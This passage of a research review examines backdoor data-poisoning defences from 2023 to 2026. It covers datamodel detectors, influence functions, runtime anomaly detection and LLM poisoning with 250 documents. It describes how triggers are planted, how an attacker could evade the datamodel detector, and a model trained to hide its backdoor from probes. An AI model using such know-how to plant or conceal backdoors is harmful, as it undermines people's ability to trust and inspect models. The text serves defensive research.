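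Real datamodels are far less accurate than this. A correlation of 0.99 leaves a typical error of about 14% of the spread in margins. Even if that spread were only one unit, the error would be about 300,000 times too large. Khaddaj and colleagues also used 100,000 networks per attack, a third as many as Ilyas and colleagues used at the same α.

Restricting what counts as a feature would remove the near-copies, and Khaddaj and colleagues say that their results would still hold with minor adaptations. But they don't say which features to allow, and their search considers every set of images. The restriction also wouldn't be enough to restore the guarantee, because even if every remaining rival had a strength of zero, δ would be 0.005 and the typical error would have to be below 0.00017.

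However, a defender doesn't need to find the exact poisoned set, since 749 of the 750 images would do just as well. Under the same simplifying assumptions, a set in which half of the poisoned images are replaced has only a quarter of the trigger's strength. To guarantee that the highest-scoring set contains at least half of the poisoned images, the typical error has to be below about a fortieth of the trigger's strength, or 0.000125, instead of an eleven-thousandth. This requirement is far weaker, but the published accuracy figures still don't show that it is met.

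The detector may still work when these conditions are not met, because the bounds are for the worst case, in which all the errors fall on the subsets that matter and all point the wrong way. An estimate for 750 images averages over more than 500,000 weights, and many of their errors probably cancel. The lemmas explain why the poisoned images should stand out in W, but only experiments can show whether they stand out enough for the search to find them.

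## How well detection from training-data influence works, 2023 to 2026

Khaddaj and colleagues tested their detector on eight attacks against ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Tests 1 to 4 used dirty-label attacks with a poison share of 1.5% or 5%. Tests 5 and 6 used clean-label attacks at the same shares, with the images made harder to recognise before the trigger was added, as Turner and colleagues had done. Tests 7 and 8 only added the trigger to correctly labelled images, and used higher shares of 5% and 10% to compensate for skipping that step.

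Some of the attacks put a fixed mark in the top left corner of the image, such as one black pixel or a small black square. Others put one of three marks on each poisoned training image, then used all three together at test time to strengthen the signal.

For each test, the researchers trained 100,000 networks on random subsets of the poisoned data. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, so sixteen V100 graphics processors, each training three networks at once, could train them all in roughly a day.

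### Finding the poisoned images

The paper grades its rankings by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

Khaddaj and colleagues first ran a check using the true list of poisoned images, which a defender would not have. They used datamodels to estimate how much the poisoned set helped each training image, and tested whether poisoned images gained more than clean ones. AUROC was between 97.0% and 99.9% in seven of the eight tests. They took this as evidence for the strongest-feature assumption. The check shows that the trigger strongly affects the images that carry it, but it compares images rather than features, so some group of clean images could still support one another even more.

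A defender has only the search scores, which did worse, with AUROCs from 74.4% to 95.5%. A detector that ranked half of the poisoned images above every clean image and the other half at random would get about 75%.

Test 2 was the exception in the first check, with an AUROC of 60.9%. The margin on poisoned images stayed flat as the number of poisoned images in the training subset increased. The networks had learned the trigger completely from half of the poison, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. Training new networks on 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 99.3%.

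The fix worked, but finding the problem required knowing which images were poisoned. A defender would see only a list of scores and couldn't tell that the trigger was missing from the top. They could try several subset fractions as a precaution, but each would require training another large batch of networks, and they would then have to decide which ranking to believe.

### Removing the backdoor

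Khaddaj and colleagues used the scores as a defence by deleting the highest-scoring 10% of images and retraining. The table shows the attack success rate before and after, alongside two of the rival defences. The last column shows the datamodel method's drop in accuracy on ordinary images, in percentage points.

| Test | AUROC of defender's scores | No defence | Spectral Signatures | Jin and colleagues | Datamodel method | Accuracy lost |
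|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Dirty-label, q = 1.5% | 94.3% | 87.9% | 73.8% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.6 |
| 2. Dirty-label, q = 5% | 92.3% | 96.4% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% | 3.3 |
| 3. Dirty-label, q = 1.5% | 74.4% | 50.5% | 10.4% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.6 |
| 4. Dirty-label, q = 5% | 80.2% | 99.2% | 95.9% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 1.6 |
| 5. Clean-label, harder images, q = 1.5% | 93.4% | 15.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 3.1 |
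| 6. Clean-label, harder images, q = 5% | 93.2% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 2.2 |
| 7. Clean-label, trigger only, q = 5% | 91.1% | 26.1% | 9.2% | 9.9% | 3.6% | 2.8 |
| 8. Clean-label, trigger only, q = 10% | 95.5% | 50.6% | 24.7% | 26.1% | 3.4% | 2.1 |

The datamodel method is the only one that worked in all eight tests. (The paper's text reports seven successes, but its figures show attack success of 3.6% or less in all eight.) Four of the attacks were weak to begin with, succeeding no more than about half the time against an undefended model.

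The defence by Jin and colleagues did slightly better than datamodels in tests 1 to 6. It also lowered accuracy by less than one point in every test and did not require training 100,000 networks. The only clear reason to prefer datamodels is the two trigger-only attacks, which break that defence's main assumption.

Activation clustering and SPECTRE did badly, leaving attack success above 18% in every test with a reported result except test 5. Hayase and colleagues had reported near-perfect results for SPECTRE at poison shares of 0.25% to 1%. The two papers used different networks, triggers and poison shares, so it is hard to say which difference explains the gap.

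Deleting 10% of CIFAR-10 removes 5,000 images. At a q of 1.5%, only 750 images are poisoned, so at least 4,250 of the deleted images were clean. A mediocre ranking could therefore still stop an attack, because the poisoned images only have to rank in the top 10%. Removing so many clean images probably also explains much of the lost accuracy.

In test 2 the researchers deleted 20% of the images, explaining that this test had more poisoned images, but a defender wouldn't know that. It is also unclear why they didn't apply the same reasoning to tests 4 and 6, which had just as many poisoned images, or to test 8, which had twice as many. In test 8 they deleted only as many images as had been poisoned, so some poisoned images must have remained because the ranking was imperfect, but the attack still mostly failed.

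### Conditions the tests left out

All eight training sets contained exactly one attack. Khaddaj and colleagues did not test the detector on clean data, on data with several unrelated triggers, or on a dataset larger than CIFAR-10. They also did not test it against an attacker who knows how it works.

The missing clean run matters because the method always deletes a fixed share of the data, so it would remove 5,000 images from an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 as well. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, measured how much eight other defences reduce accuracy when there is no working backdoor to remove. For each poisoned model, they trained a twin in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to create a working backdoor, and ran the same defence on both. In their main comparison on CIFAR-10, seven defences lowered the twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points, and the eighth ruined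 the twin. Most of these defences repair a trained model rather than filter its data, so the results are only weak evidence about datamodels, but the same experiment would work for them.

An attacker who knew about the detector could deliberately recreate the conditions of test 2 by using an obvious trigger and many poisoned images. Evading a human reviewer calls for the opposite, a subtle trigger and few poisoned images. The defender could respond by using smaller subsets, but it is unclear from these tests which side would win.

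These gaps are typical of the field. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defences, found that researchers almost never test a defence against attackers who know about it. Its experiments also showed that results on toy benchmarks do not carry over to realistic ones.

### Cheaper estimates of influence

Training 100,000 networks is feasible for a model that takes 40 seconds to train, but not for a large one. By the time Mądry's group published the detector, it had a method that needed less computation. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) trains only a handful of networks. It approximates each network near its final weights with a model whose output changes linearly with the weights. It then uses random projection to compress the gradients, which measure how each weight affects the output. The resulting problem resembles logistic regression, for which statisticians have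 long had a formula that estimates the effect of leaving out one training example.

The linear datamodeling score measures how well an attribution method predicts the outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the training data. The prediction for each subset is the sum of the method's scores for the examples in it, and the linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the real outputs over many subsets. By this measure, TRAK could match datamodels on CIFAR-10 and on a language task while running 100 to 1,000 times faster.

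A defender could reduce computation further by studying a small model instead of the large one. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) asked whether training data affects small and large models in the same way. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different data sets and compared the losses on six test sets. Models with 57 million parameters used 175 times less computation than models with 760 million, yet their losses generally rose and fell together as the training data changed. With 40 million parameters, the losses matched poorly on two of the six test sets.

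The researchers also used small image networks to estimate TRAK scores for a large one. On ImageNet, the linear datamodeling score fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the small network was 1,000 times smaller. Even 0.21 is low, which they attribute to the randomness of training and the limits of current estimation methods. Their experiments did not include backdoors, and a small network can't reveal a trigger that it fails to learn.

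A good score on random subsets also doesn't guarantee that a method will find poisoned examples. *TRAK*'s test measures how well the sum of attribution scores over thousands of examples predicts an output, but a defender needs the few hundred poisoned examples to rank above all the others.

### Tracing back from a known failure

Later methods mostly do not attempt the hardest part of the problem, finding a trigger that nobody has seen. *Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the defender has caught the model making at least one mistake caused by the poison, such as reading a stop sign as a speed limit. It then looks for the training images responsible.

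They start from influence functions, an older tool from statistics. The influence of a training image on a test image is

(gradient of the test image's loss)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · (gradient of the training image's loss),

where H describes how the training loss curves around the final weights. A large value means that giving the training image slightly more weight would make the model more confident in its answer on the test image.

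Used directly, such scores often work poorly. At most 3.2% of the images flagged by TRAK or EK-FAC (a leading approximation of the formula) were poisoned in tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) reports similarly poor results for influence-based methods. In its test, 1% of the training images had a small black-and-white grid in one corner, with a different grid for each class. The paper's own method, which does not use standard influence functions, found nearly all the relevant images.

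The remedy in *Δ-Influence* is to measure how the influence changes when the defender breaks the link between the trigger and the wrong answer:

1. Compute the influence of every training image on the misclassified test image.
2. Give the test image a random label, and blur it, rotate it or shift its colours.
3. Compute the influences again and record the change for each training image.
4. Repeat with several different alterations.
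5. Flag the training images whose influence drops sharply in nearly all of them.
6. Retrain without the flagged images, or use a faster method to remove their effect.

The researchers tried three attacks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18, a larger network than ResNet-9. After retraining without the flagged images, the attack succeeded less than 5% of the time in all six cases. The next best methods achieved this in three cases. Most of the flagged images were harmless. For a faint pattern spread across whole CIFAR-10 images, the method found all 500 poisoned images, but only 13.3% of the images it flagged were poisoned, so it must have discarded more than 3,000 clean ones. On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, starting from five known failures instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poisoned from 49% to 67% for a simple patch.

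One of the attacks, Witches' Brew, leaves the labels correct and targets a single test image. On CIFAR-10, the method found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, yet removing them stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 80.6% instead had no effect on the attack.

The researchers also tried starting from a known poisoned training image instead of the misclassified test image. On CIFAR-10, the attack still succeeded every time. They argue that poisoned images influence one another less than they jointly influence their target. This suggests a possible weakness in the datamodel detector, which relies on poisoned training images supporting one another. The weakness may not apply to ordinary backdoors, because their poisoned images all share a trigger with the test input.

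### Language models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, applied the same idea to language models. Their method, RepT, needs the fine-tuning data and a prompt that produces the bad response. For each training example and for the bad response, it records the model's internal state at one layer at the end of the prompt, and the gradient that shows how this state would have to change to produce the first word of the response. It then ranks the training examples by how closely their records match those of the bad response.

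The test of RepT used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each backdoored by fine-tuning a small set of added weights. In each model, at least 99.7% of the 250 training examples RepT ranked highest were poisoned. The best of six other methods reached only 24%, even among its top ten. The test was fairly easy for RepT because the poisoned examples share both a trigger and a type of response with the prompt used for the search.

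Bad approximations may not fully explain the rivals' low scores. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used a simple model for which they could compute influence exactly. The ranking of training examples still changed depending on whether they measured the effect on the loss, the score of one class or a margin. They found that using the loss, the usual choice, can hide the examples responsible for a particular behaviour. A defender therefore has to know which behaviour to investigate, which is another reason why a known failure helps so much.

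### Detection while the model is running

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) presents a method that does not need the training data. The defender needs the model's weights and a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally. The method flags suspicious inputs as they arrive but does not remove the backdoor.

The detector makes many small random changes to the model's weights and records how the loss changes on each trusted input and on the new input, using the model's own answer as the new input's label. If the model identifies a picture of an aeroplane by recognising wings, its loss on that picture should rise and fall with its losses on trusted aeroplanes, but if the answer comes from a trigger, the losses should be nearly unrelated. This detector therefore looks for an input whose loss changes don't match those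 of any trusted example, whereas the 2023 detector looks for examples that strongly influence one another.

Defences were scored on a scale that combines attack success and accuracy, where a defence that changes nothing gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. On image models with a q of 5%, the best version averaged 0.93 across four data sets, with up to seven attacks on each, and the best rival got 0.83. At a q of 0.1%, the lead shrank, with scores of 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave the best result, which a defender could not do without knowing which inputs carry the trigger.

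The new method did better on language models, with an AUROC of at least 98% in every test. In one test, the trigger was any user biography that suggested the user was a software engineer, and the best method that inspects latent representations reached 76%. In another, the attacker had trained the model to hide the backdoor from methods that inspect latent representations. Those methods reached at most 91%, while the new method separated the inputs perfectly.

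The method from Lyons Keenan and colleagues takes more compute than inspecting latent representations, which usually requires a single pass through the network. They suggest first running a monitor that needs little compute, then using their method only on the inputs it flags. The trusted set could also be hard to obtain, because the defender has to trust both the model's answers and how it reached them.

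### Stronger attacks

Attacks also improved over this period. Poisoning that lowers a neural network's overall accuracy had long seemed hard to carry out. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Mądry's group, presented an attack that cut a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 92% to 78% by altering 2.5% of the training images. The best earlier attack lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point under the same rules. The new attack was designed for a slightly modified training procedure, but it still lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 82.6% under a standard one.

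Backdoors in large language models also needed very little poison. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, adding 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by random text. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the phrase, although the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100, the attack did not work reliably at any size. UK AISI's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* points out that almost anyone can publish text that ends up in a training set.

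A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish is fairly harmless, and earlier research found it harder to plant backdoors that insert faulty code or bypass safety training. It is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough to plant a backdoor in models above 13 billion parameters.

These results mean that the poison share can shrink as models grow. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, nearly 10,000 times less than the smallest q in the 2023 tests. Deleting the top 10% of a training set to remove them would be extremely wasteful, and training thousands of such models to estimate datamodels is infeasible. But the same number of documents worked on the smallest and largest models, so a defender might be able to search for the poison with a small model. Neither the scaling study by Mądry's group nor the 250-document experiment tested this.
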